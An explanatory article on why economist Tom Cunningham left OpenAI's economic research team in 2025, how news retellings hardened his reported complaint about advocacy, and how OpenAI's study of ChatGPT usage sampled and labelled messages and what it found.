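# Why economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, and how the company handles research on AI's economic effects

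## Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research team

Tom Cunningham is an economist who worked at OpenAI from 2023 until September 2025. He spent the later part of that time on its economic research team, which studies how people use AI and how it affects work and the economy. On 9 December 2025, WIRED reported his departure and his complaint that the team was moving away from impartial research and towards work that promoted the company. On 3 February 2026, the Financial Times named him in an article about senior staff leaving OpenAI.

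Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, but a Financial Times article from early 2026 can give the impression that he left that year. The article, which also ran under licence in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), lists him among people who left "in recent months". The others include Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January 2026, and Andrea Vallone, a policy researcher who joined the rival company Anthropic that same month. The article states much further down that Cunningham left "last year" and that WIRED had the story first. It is mainly about resources. Ten current and former employees told the reporters that OpenAI was steering them towards ChatGPT and away from longer-term research, which Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, denied. The one sentence on Cunningham's reasons concerns impartiality and does not mention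 resources.

The September date for Cunningham's departure comes from WIRED's reporting. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) also give September, but both retell the WIRED story, so they don't independently confirm it. Cunningham's résumé gives only years. It lists OpenAI until 2025 and, from 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. His own account therefore rules out a 2026 departure.

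Another economist, Scott Cunningham, also has a link to OpenAI but no part in this story. His *What I Learned at the OpenAI Economics Event* (2025) describes a gathering that the company held in San Francisco that spring.

### An economist in technology companies

According to his online résumé, Tom Cunningham earned a philosophy degree at Otago in New Zealand in 1998, then spent about six years as a programmer, manager and analyst, first at a maker of customer-management software and then at the film-rental company LOVEFiLM. He finished a PhD in economics at the London School of Economics in 2012. After postdoctoral posts at Harvard and Tel Aviv, he was an assistant professor at the Institute for International Economic Studies in Stockholm from 2013 to 2015. His academic work was mostly about how people make decisions, and included a paper on detecting influences on a choice that the chooser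 doesn't acknowledge.

He then left academia for Facebook (now Meta), where he was a research scientist from 2015 to 2020. He was a senior data scientist at Twitter in 2021 and 2022. After a fellowship at the Integrity Institute, where he worked on content moderation, he joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024.

Economists at technology companies usually do work that has little to do with the wider economy. Cunningham says he worked on problems such as how advertisers would respond to redesigned ad auctions, what to charge for a subscription, whether one of the company's products was taking users from another, and how to handle antitrust questions. Much of his work was designing experiments, which is hard when users affect one another. Suppose a company gives half its users a new messaging feature and compares them with the other half. Users with the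 feature write to users without it, so the second group's behavior changes too, and the comparison gives the wrong answer. Economists call this spillover a network effect, and Cunningham spent years on methods for measuring it.

Findings of that sort are private by default, and outsiders don't expect to read them. OpenAI's economic research team also does in-house research, meaning research by a company's own employees, usually on data that outsiders cannot see. But it publishes some of this research, on questions that matter to governments and workers as well as to the company. So when Cunningham changed teams within OpenAI in 2024, he gained an audience outside the company. His later complaint makes little sense without that audience, since an economist who sets ad prices has no particular claim to be impartial about the firm.

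At METR he still works on economic questions, but he spends more of his time on the AI systems themselves. His METR staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*, lists work on measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, analyzing benchmarks, and modeling what happens when AI speeds up the development of AI.

### How the team came about

OpenAI's economic work began as a branch of AI safety. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) published *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* in March, about eight months before ChatGPT came out. It focused on Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code and solved 28.8% of one set of test problems. They did not expect Codex to cause large-scale disruption, but they thought a later model might, and that the company should learn to measure such effects before it had to decide whether to release one.

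Their clearest concern was job displacement, in which machines take over people's work. They cited studies linking it to long periods of lower earnings, worse physical and mental health, family disruption, and lower educational attainment among displaced workers' children. They also cited research linking sharp falls in the demand for labour to social unrest. They called the problem one of "socio-economic safety" and proposed studying productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality.

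They also intended evidence on economic effects to inform public policy, the design of AI systems, and OpenAI's own decisions on "if, when, and how" to deploy a system. An economist whose results affect whether a product ships can produce a finding that costs the company money, apart from any embarrassment its publication might cause.

Manning and colleagues saw at least part of the difficulty with doing such work inside the company. They wrote that AI developers need to support outside researchers and should not keep the work exclusively in-house. The reason they gave was that partnerships would yield better evidence, not that a company might be a poor judge of its own effects. OpenAI (2022) made the same commitment in its public call for collaborators. The company has since edited that web page, which mentions ChatGPT but carries a date from before ChatGPT existed. However, the matching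 passage in the agenda shows that the commitment dates from 2022.

For a time the economists were part of policy research. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, places the post on the Policy Research team and describes AI as a possible "source of economic disruption". The person hired would forecast economic effects, run experiments and pilot studies, and evaluate policies to limit the harm. They would also study how the speed, order and pricing of OpenAI's releases could reduce the risk of inequality and concentrated power.

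The best-known work from this period is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper that measures each occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. It uses O\*NET, a database that breaks 1,016 US occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, human raters and the GPT-4 model judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would reduce the time a person needs. If ten of a job's twenty tasks would go faster, and all tasks count equally, the job is half exposed.

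By this measure, about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The results depend heavily on assumptions about what people will build. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language models of the time alone. Including other generative models and supporting software raised the figure to as much as 49%.

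None of these numbers is a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how fast anyone would adopt the technology, and they defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". The exposure score is the same whether a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast takes on more clients or the firm employs fewer lawyers.

OpenAI's chief economist has made this point with a family story. *AI会带来失业？*, 杨's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, quotes him telling central bankers in Portugal in mid-2026 about his father, also an economist, who brought his first personal computer into the office in 1985. His father's job looked highly exposed to the new machine, but he simply stopped running his regressions on a mainframe with punched cards, ran them at his desk, and got more done. The story is a fair illustration of exposure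 without displacement, but it leaves out the people whose whole occupation was punching cards, and who lost that work to the same technology.

### The 2024 transfer

By 2024 the economists were a sub-team of AGI Readiness, a group under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote both the 2022 agenda and the exposure paper, led the sub-team. Brundage's group advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

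That arrangement ended in October 2024. On 22 October OpenAI (2024) named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist. Chatterji was a professor of business and public policy at Duke University who had been chief economist of the US Commerce Department and had coordinated the Biden White House's $52 billion programme for the semiconductor industry. The next day Brundage announced that he was leaving. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that economic research would move under Chatterji and that the company would spread the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams.

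Brundage, who had overseen the economists, left OpenAI about eleven months before Cunningham did. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, an article in Fortune, speculated that the loss of the economists may have been a final straw, but acknowledged that Brundage did not say this in his post. Brundage wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish. He also wanted to be less biased, which he thought was hard for anyone judging a company from the inside while seeing their colleagues every day. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but for him the limits had "become too much". He was describing policy research in general and did not accuse anyone of holding back economic results.

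The official description of the work also changed. The 2022 agenda had started from safety and the harms of losing a job. OpenAI announced that Chatterji would lead research into how AI would influence "economic growth and job creation", including the effects of building data centres and other infrastructure, long-term trends in the labour market, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. The company hoped the research would help others "identify and prepare for challenges" and help OpenAI serve its developers and business customers. It did not mention displacement in the announcement. This omission is weak evidence of a change in the research itself, because companies write hiring announcements to sound cheerful, and they are a poor guide to what a team goes on to study.

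Cunningham probably joined the economists while they still reported to Brundage, then spent most of a year under Chatterji, the new chief economist. He says he began working on AI's economic effects in mid-2024, a few months before Chatterji arrived. This timeline assumes he changed teams when he began that work, since he doesn't give the month of the move.

### What the economists can see

The team's great advantage is usage data, since OpenAI has a record of what people do with its products, including their conversations. Government statisticians can survey workers about whether they use AI, but the answers are rough because people may not remember or may prefer not to say. Exposure scores show where AI could be useful, but not whether anyone uses it there.

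In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, he, Chatterji and other colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, the largest study of ChatGPT conversations up to then. They released it as a working paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that circulates economists' work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, using methods meant to protect users' privacy. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

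A working paper is a research paper released before peer review, when other specialists check it for a journal. Economists normally publish this way first, and a paper may shape debate for years before a journal accepts it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) carries the Federal Reserve's standard notice on its front page, which describes the Fed's staff working papers as "preliminary materials circulated to stimulate discussion and critical comment". OpenAI's economists follow normal practice when they publish working papers, but the public first sees these papers before any journal referee has reviewed them.

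Usage data is also incomplete. A log of someone asking ChatGPT for marketing copy doesn't show whether their employer then hired one fewer copywriter. To find that out, an economist has to combine usage records with data on hiring and pay, which is mostly held elsewhere. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was still inviting proposals on how to "move beyond AI exposure" and measure which occupations actually face displacement or growth.

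That invitation was for the Economic Research Exchange, a programme that pays outside academics $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, to work with OpenAI's data. The company now lists fourteen projects in the first group, along with three professors who work on the team part-time and three visiting graduate students. For everyone else, it releases aggregated figures. In October 2026 it published data on ChatGPT use across 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, described in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

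Outsiders can therefore see much more than they could when Cunningham left, but OpenAI still sets the limits. Researchers in the Exchange must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get approved product and usage data, and the company has ruled out sharing conversation data with them "under any circumstances". An academic who doubts how the 2025 study sorted its conversations into topics cannot re-sort them.

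## What is known about why he left

Tom Cunningham has not publicly explained why he left OpenAI. In notes on AI and the economy that he put on his website in September 2025, he wrote that he had just left the company, that he would explain why "another time", and that he was joining METR to work on measuring what AI systems can do. All other evidence about his reasons is second-hand, from people who talked to reporters about him or from writers who had read the reporters' stories.

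In the notes, Cunningham was quick to say where he was going but put off saying why he had left. The delay is weak evidence that he had more to say about OpenAI. Someone who leaves only for a better job can usually say so in the same sentence, but people also put off explanations because they are busy or don't want to embarrass colleagues they have just published a paper with.

Cunningham doesn't appear to have explained his departure since. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, his draft blog post from 6 October 2025, is about conversations at a conference and contains nothing on his leaving. His résumé gives no reason either, and METR's staff biography of him mentions OpenAI only to credit him with research on how people use ChatGPT. He declined to comment when WIRED asked him in December. Nobody has reported whether he did so out of discretion, because of a confidentiality agreement, or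 because he had nothing to add.

### The parting message

Nearly everything written about why Cunningham left comes from one WIRED article, which Ben's Bites' *OpenAI has become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms* credits to Maxwell Zeff. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the article's opening paragraphs. Four anonymous sources told Zeff that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this perceived pullback had "contributed to" the departure of at least two people from the economic research team in recent months, including Cunningham.

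WIRED reported that Cunningham left after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. The article introduced this claim with "WIRED has learned" and did not identify a source. In an internal message he shared when he left, Cunningham wrote that the team faced a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to WIRED's "sources familiar with the situation".

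WIRED didn't put those phrases in quotation marks, so a reader can't tell whether Cunningham wrote "advocacy arm" or something milder that a source remembered that way. WIRED obtained a copy of an internal memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote after Cunningham left, and quoted whole sentences from it. But the magazine only paraphrased Cunningham's message, which suggests that Zeff never had the text.

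Kwon's memo lends the story some support. WIRED described it as a response to these concerns, which means a senior executive knew about the complaint and thought it needed an answer. The four people probably didn't invent the dispute, then, but they may have misquoted the message or remembered only its sharpest line.

Even if the paraphrase is fair, a tension between analysis and advocacy implies that the team was still doing some analysis. Cunningham was describing the direction in which he thought the team was moving. He did not say in either of the statements WIRED reported that OpenAI had published anything false or that anyone had told him to change a result.

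Neither statement mentions negative findings. The four sources made the allegation of selective publication, meaning that the company chose which findings to release based on what they showed. Cunningham's reported complaint was that *high-quality* research had become difficult to publish. That can happen for ordinary reasons, such as legal reviews that take months, privacy rules that block the most useful data, or a manager who prefers a short report to a long paper. It can also happen because careful work produces results the company doesn't like. The four sources linked his departure to unwelcome results, and they may well have been right, since they seem to have known the team, but Cunningham hasn't confirmed the link.

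Even less is known about the other departure. WIRED named only Cunningham and wrote that he left the company "entirely", so the other person may have moved to a different team at OpenAI. Zoë Hitzig, one of Cunningham's six co-authors on the usage study, resigned two months after the article appeared, so she wasn't that person.

Hitzig explained her reasons under her own name in a guest essay for The New York Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she left over OpenAI's introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She accepted that AI models are expensive to run and that ads bring in money, but she believed OpenAI might be losing interest in the larger problems AI poses for society. That worry has something in common with Cunningham's reported complaint, though her essay is evidence only of her own reasons.

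### The Financial Times and the turn to ChatGPT

The Financial Times appears to give a different reason. Its article, which ran under more than one title, including *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), attributed Cunningham's exit, like Tworek's and Vallone's, to the "strategic shift" towards ChatGPT. In the copy that The Irish Times carried, only a later paragraph specifically about Cunningham gives the loss of impartial research as the reason instead.

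The newspaper's paragraph about Cunningham cites only WIRED and adds nothing about his motives to what WIRED had already reported. The information the newspaper attributed to its own sources was about resources. Its sentence on Cunningham's reasons is therefore probably a summary of WIRED's story, so the two articles should not be counted as independent evidence.

The two reasons may be the same, given how researchers competed for resources. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for the computing "credits" they need to start a project. People close to the company told the Financial Times that staff who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to find out whether an idea worked.

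Tworek's case fits this closely. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that he asked for more computing power and staff, that leadership turned him down, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising.

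Competition for resources doesn't explain Cunningham's departure well. An economist who sorts chat logs needs some computing power, but far less than developing a new kind of model takes. He mainly needs access to data and permission to publish, which OpenAI can give him without taking either from another project. Cunningham's best-known work there was also about ChatGPT, the product that was getting priority for resources.

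The timing also fits poorly with the idea that he left over a shortage of credits. In February 2026 the Financial Times described refusals "over recent months", and Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared his "code red" over improving ChatGPT in December 2025, about three months after Cunningham left. The competition for credits may have started earlier, but no one has reported that the economists were short of anything, and OpenAI's public position was that it had expanded the team's scope.

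Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Her reported difficulty came from the company's main product but did not involve a shortage of computing power. She did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Of the three people the article groups together, only Tworek has a reported reason for leaving that matches its main claim.

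Concern about impartiality is a better-supported explanation for Cunningham's departure than commercial pressure, although the support is second-hand. Commercial pressure is plausible as background to all three exits, since a company that has to justify a $500 billion valuation has a motive to concentrate its computers on its most popular product and to prefer economic research that makes that product look good. But it does not explain Cunningham's specific complaint. More computing power might have kept Tworek at OpenAI, whereas a bigger budget would not have addressed Cunningham's reported concern, because a large team can promote its employer just as easily as a small one.

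Tworek's exit is also useful because there is both a public account of it and an anonymous one. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026 and a few days later recorded Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview of more than an hour. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek*, a summary of that interview, describes an exit without acrimony, which he saw as a natural evolution. The reports of refused requests and a stand-off come from the anonymous sources. He may have been polite in public while they were frank, or they may have remembered the quarrel better than the rest of his seven years there. The anonymous account is the more dramatic of the two, and it is the only kind available for Cunningham's departure.

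### How retellings hardened the wording

WIRED's headline made a stronger claim than its article. The article said the team faced a tension between rigorous work and advocacy, while the headline said an OpenAI staffer alleged that its research was "drifting into AI advocacy". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* went further, saying Cunningham had written that the team was "pretty much functioning" as the company's advocacy arm. It left out the suggestion that the team was still doing rigorous work.

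Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, published by Futurism, changed "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm". Propaganda suggests an intent to mislead, whereas an advocate may argue for one side honestly, as a lawyer does. In the headline, the departing researcher also accuses OpenAI of hiding the truth, which is much closer to the anonymous sources' allegation than to anything WIRED attributed to Cunningham. eWeek similarly wrote that the departing researcher accused the company of "silencing research". WIRED had written that the pullback contributed to two departures from a team, but Landymore wrote that at least two people had quit the company.

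The podcast host Dana Whitaker later told listeners that Cunningham had warned of the team becoming "basically, a propaganda arm". Whitaker named Futurism as the source and WIRED as Futurism's source. By then the message had passed from Cunningham to an unnamed source, then to Zeff, Landymore and Whitaker, and at least two of them had reworded it.

TechBriefly (2026) put a paraphrase of WIRED's sentence in quotation marks, writing that Cunningham cited a tension between rigorous analysis and "serving as an informal promotional entity" for OpenAI. Someone, or some software, seems to have replaced WIRED's words with synonyms, so that "de facto" became "informal" and "advocacy arm" became "promotional entity". Readers looking for Cunningham's own words may now find a quotation that no reporter with a source attributed to him.

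The Greek Courier (2025), a blog, claimed that the team defended the idea that AI would be a net positive "even when internal models suggested more mixed outcomes". If true, this would be the most important detail in the affair, because it would mean that OpenAI had a specific unwelcome result and argued against it in public. But the passage offers no evidence that such models existed, and WIRED did not report any.

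Other retellings changed the cause. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Focus Triggers Senior Staff Exodus* (Sen, 2026), which summarised the Financial Times, attributed all three exits to the company's decision to put more resources into language models. DigiconAsia offered the economist's "real reason", implying that he had earlier given a false one. The table traces the main claims back as far as possible.

| Claim | Source | Distance from first hand |
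|---|---|---|
| He had left, would explain later, and was joining METR | Cunningham's notes, September 2025 | First hand |
| The team faced a tension between analysis and advocacy | WIRED | Second hand, from unnamed people who described his message |
| High-quality research had become difficult to publish | WIRED | Unknown, since WIRED did not indicate who said so |
| He left over the shift to ChatGPT | Financial Times | Unknown, and the same article gives another reason |
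| The team was acting as a "propaganda arm" | Landymore | A rewording of WIRED's paraphrase |
| Internal models showed mixed outcomes | The Greek Courier | No traceable origin |

### The pull of METR

All of this concerns what may have pushed Cunningham out of OpenAI, but the little first-hand evidence is mostly about what drew him to METR. His later work supports that evidence.

In the October post, written within weeks of his leaving, Cunningham complained that economists had produced few forecasts of what strong AI would do to wages or employment and had no standard way to define how capable an AI system is. He thought the best concrete measure was probably METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. He also arranged the evidence on AI's effects in five stages: what AI can do, its effect on productivity, who adopts it, what they use it for, and changes in hiring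 and wages. METR's measurements belong to the first stage and the usage study to the fourth.

An economist who sees the problem this way has a good reason to leave a company's usage data for an organisation that measures AI systems, even if the company publishes everything he writes. There is some circularity here, because by October he had already chosen METR and would naturally speak well of its work. Still, he went on to do what he had said he was going there for. In July 2026 he and a colleague summarised a paper they had written with seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, on how far AI could speed up the development of better AI. In August, as METR lists it, he and Nate Rush followed with *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*

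METR could not, however, offer Cunningham OpenAI's records of how people use ChatGPT, which an economist would be reluctant to give up. He now has to ask for the kind of information that a company's own researchers may be able to look up. In the July summary, published by METR (2026), he and his colleague wrote that AI companies could release many more facts about how AI is changing their own research, and pointed to a "wish list" in the paper. They did not sound resentful, though. They acknowledged that the companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months, and cited the document OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 model as one example.

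The most likely explanation is that Cunningham was unhappy about what the team could publish and also preferred to work at METR. That preference explains where he went, but not his parting message about advocacy or his decision to put off explaining his departure, which seem more naturally explained by dissatisfaction with OpenAI. The reporting doesn't establish how much each reason mattered, or whether he would have stayed if publishing had been easier.

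Landymore cited OpenAI's September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT as an example of suspiciously glowing research, without mentioning that Cunningham co-wrote it. Cunningham has never disowned the report, which was his team's most prominent work. He lists it first among the working papers on his résumé, and he cited it in his October post as a source of data on what people do with AI. This complicates the harsher accounts of why he left, but the report's publication doesn't disprove his complaint, since other papers may not have been published.

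## The study of how people use ChatGPT

The study that Landymore found suspiciously glowing is Cunningham's main published work from his time at OpenAI, and the best example of what the economic research team could publish then. It covers what people ask ChatGPT for, how much of that is for work, and how both changed over about a year.

In spring 2025, Harvard economist David Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI's headquarters when Chatterji proposed a joint study using the company's internal data, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). Deming is the only one of the seven authors who didn't list OpenAI as an affiliation. Zoë Hitzig and Christopher Ong had posts at both OpenAI and Harvard, and Chatterji also listed Duke. A Harvard ethics board approved the study.

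### The sample

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that these users made up around 10% of the world's adults and wrote that no earlier technology had spread so fast. For their main sample, they randomly selected messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). They left out business and education accounts, under-18s, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in, as the United Nations University notes in its summary.

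OpenAI has since built a larger dataset with the same labels. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, that dataset also excludes deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and everyone who has told the company not to train models on their messages. If the 2025 study had the same exclusions, it probably missed some work use even on personal accounts, because people who handle clients' confidential information have more reason to opt out.

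Accounts of the study differ on its size. OpenAI's announcement gave 1.5 million conversations. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, a reprinted Washington Post story, gave 1.5 million users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* gave more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users.

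These figures almost certainly describe two samples. The researchers picked one message from each conversation in their main sample, so 1.1 million conversations would have given them 1.1 million messages, not 1.58 million. The larger number fits the sample of 130,000 users, who would have contributed about twelve messages each. A sample of conversations is suitable for estimating what people in general use ChatGPT for, but comparing kinds of people requires several messages from each person. On this reading, OpenAI's "1.5 million conversations" should have been "1.5 million messages", and the figure of 1.5 million users is wrong.

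Taking one message per conversation also affects the 2025 study's results, because it gives short and long conversations equal weight. If one person asks a single question about a recipe and another sends nine messages while fixing a computer program, half of the conversations are about programming, but nine-tenths of the messages are. The study therefore understates programming's share of ChatGPT messages if programmers tend to have long conversations. In the later dataset, OpenAI samples messages directly, and it acknowledges that this changes some of the reported shares.

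### How a message gets its labels

No researcher read the messages. In the later dataset, which OpenAI built in much the same way, an internal tool first removes personal details and separates the text from the user's account. A language model then labels each message according to written instructions, and the researchers work only with the labels.

Suppose someone pastes in a complaint to HR and asks ChatGPT to rewrite it, then adds "shorter, please". That last message is unclear on its own, so the model that labels it also receives up to ten earlier messages from the conversation. It labels the message as work, as a request to edit text the user provided, and as a request for ChatGPT to do something rather than answer a question. The researchers could have given each conversation one label instead, but many people keep a single conversation going indefinitely and switch between subjects.

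OpenAI has published the full instructions for the model that labels messages. For the work label, the model must decide whether the last message seems likely to relate to "doing some work/employment". The instructions include "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that doesn't. The model must answer with a single digit. It must also not carry out any request in the conversation, because it could otherwise respond to a request for an email by writing the email instead of labeling the request.

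The model had no information about the user's job, so it could not distinguish a nurse asking about a drug for a patient from a son asking about the same drug for his mother if they typed the same words. Schoolwork is a larger problem. The instruction is about employment, so a student's essay normally counts as non-work, as recipes and holiday plans do. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study by outside researchers, used three categories instead of two and found that coursework was about as common as work in its sample of chats. Much of what the 2025 study counted as non-work may therefore be people training for jobs.

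The researchers checked the labels by comparing the model's answers with human judgments. To avoid having anyone read private ChatGPT messages, they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share for research. This is sensible, but it tests the labels on conversations from different people than those in the study. UNU warns that the model can make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations. Such errors could matter a good deal, since most ChatGPT users live outside the English-speaking world.

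Labelling errors probably matter far more than sampling error. A random sample of 1.1 million messages over fourteen months is nearly 80,000 a month, enough that chance alone would rarely move an estimate of 27% by more than about 0.3 percentage points. But if the true share of work messages were 25% and the model mislabelled 5% of work messages and 5% of the others, it would correctly label 23.75% of all messages as work and wrongly add another 3.75%. The measured share would be 27.5%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

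Measured changes over time are more reliable. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate every month, its errors make a real change look smaller but don't create a false one. The classifier is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in the share of work messages, unless people's messages changed in a way that made its labels less accurate.

The researchers also wanted to know who was sending the messages. They handled employment and education data separately, in what they call a data clean room, a protected system where researchers can run only queries approved in advance. It returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, so the researchers could learn what share of graduates' messages were about work without seeing any individual graduate's record. As a result, small occupations were missing from some results. The researchers also couldn't use the system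 to compare one person's use of ChatGPT before and after being made redundant.

Anyone can reuse the instructions on other chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies the work label and the asking-or-doing label to Australian conversations from WildChat. Outsiders can also request the original study's code, but not the messages.

### What people asked for

The topic labels sort messages into 24 narrow categories, which the researchers combined into seven broad ones. Three of these broad categories account for nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance covers tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, and coming up with ideas. Writing includes producing new text, editing and translation. Seeking information covers facts, products and recipes, and is the closest to an ordinary web search.

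*What ChatGPT Users Want* puts practical guidance at 28.3% of ChatGPT use, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives 29%, 24% and 24%. Both sets of figures appear to be right. The first looks like an average over the whole sample, and the second describes its final months, after writing had fallen from 36% to 24% in a year and seeking information had risen from 14% to 24%.

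Writing is still the most common use at work, making up about 40% of work messages. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to correct, translate or summarise existing text rather than write something new. Tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of all messages.

Computer programming accounts for only 4.2% of messages. The broader category of technical help, which also includes mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% to 5% in a year. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues used the last two figures to challenge the idea that people mainly want chatbots for therapy and companionship. But at the volume of June 2025, 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day, enough to justify worrying about people who become attached to ChatGPT.

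The study also sorts messages by what the user wants back. Someone who asks what to look for in a health plan is *asking*, someone who wants an email rewritten is *doing*, and someone who only wants to chat or share a feeling is *expressing*. Of all messages, 49% were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Of work-related messages, 56% were doing and 35% asking.

The distinction between asking ChatGPT for advice and having it do a task was probably the study's most useful contribution to the economics of AI. Exposure scores count the tasks that AI could speed up, so they are less suited to measuring the effects of advice. A manager who asks ChatGPT whether to expand into a new town still does the whole task of deciding, but may decide better or worse as a result. Chatterji and colleagues called this use decision support. They found that asking had grown faster than doing and that users seemed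 happier with the answers they got when asking.

The researchers also matched messages to 332 work activities in the O\*NET database, then combined those activities into 41. eDiscovery Today reports that 81% of work messages fell into two broad groups. One is finding, recording and interpreting information, and the other is making decisions, solving problems, giving advice and thinking creatively. The pattern was similar across occupations. Even salespeople used ChatGPT more for making decisions and solving problems than for selling.

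The labels may partly explain the similarity. "Making decisions and solving problems" could describe almost any question a person asks at work, and a chatbot can't do physical tasks. The result shows that office workers use ChatGPT for the thinking parts of their jobs, but not that a salesperson and an engineer benefit equally from it.

Use at work also varies by education and occupation. Among users with graduate education, 48% of messages were about work, compared with 37% for those without a bachelor's degree. The share was 57% for users in computer-related jobs and 40% for those in non-professional jobs. All four figures are above the 27% for all users in June 2025. The people in this comparison were probably more likely than average to have a job, and their messages may also include earlier months, when a larger share of ChatGPT's traffic was about work. The gaps between groups are therefore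 more informative than the percentages themselves.

### How work use grew while its share fell

The paper's best-known finding is that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Work messages also increased, though more slowly, according to the paper's daily message counts, which eDiscovery Today reproduces.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
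| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Non-work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |
| Work as a share of total | 47% | 27% | |

Work messages more than tripled, but total messages grew almost sixfold, so the share of messages that were for work fell from 47.2% to about 27% (47.2% × 3.36 ÷ 5.82). Work messages would have had to reach about 1,240 million a day to keep their original share.

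Technical help fell from 12% of messages to 5%. If those shares hold for the months in the table, the number of technical help messages still rose, from about 54 million a day to 131 million.

New users explain only a minority of the shift towards personal use. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from within groups of people who had joined at the same time. This suggests that existing users were finding more personal uses for ChatGPT, but business accounts could also contribute to the shift. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages move to accounts outside the sample while their personal messages stay in it. The share of work messages on their personal accounts then falls, even if they are using ChatGPT more at work than before.

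The paper doesn't show how much of the fall comes from this. OpenAI's later data also covers only personal accounts. In *Signals individual data*, which was updated in October 2026 and still lists Cunningham and Hitzig among its authors, the company warns that leaving out business accounts and its coding product probably makes business and technical use look smaller than it is.

### The comparison with Claude

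Programming looks much more important in a study Anthropic published earlier in 2025. Handa and colleagues matched millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of use. They estimated that people worked with Claude to do or learn something in 57% of use, and handed a task over to it in the other 43%.

One reason for the difference is that the two chatbots attract different people. Chatterji and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's much larger audience made their data a better guide to the average chatbot user, and they were surely right. But data on the average user isn't the best for every purpose. Someone worried about programmers' jobs would learn more from data on the tools programmers choose, and many choose Claude.

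The researchers also counted different things. Handa and colleagues set out to match conversations to the tasks people do in their jobs, so a request for a bedtime story was of little use to them unless it fit some occupation. Chatterji and colleagues counted every message and found that most had nothing to do with paid work. Programming would therefore have a smaller share in their study even if both studies had covered the same kinds of users. Technical help made up about 10% of ChatGPT's work messages, twice its share of all messages.

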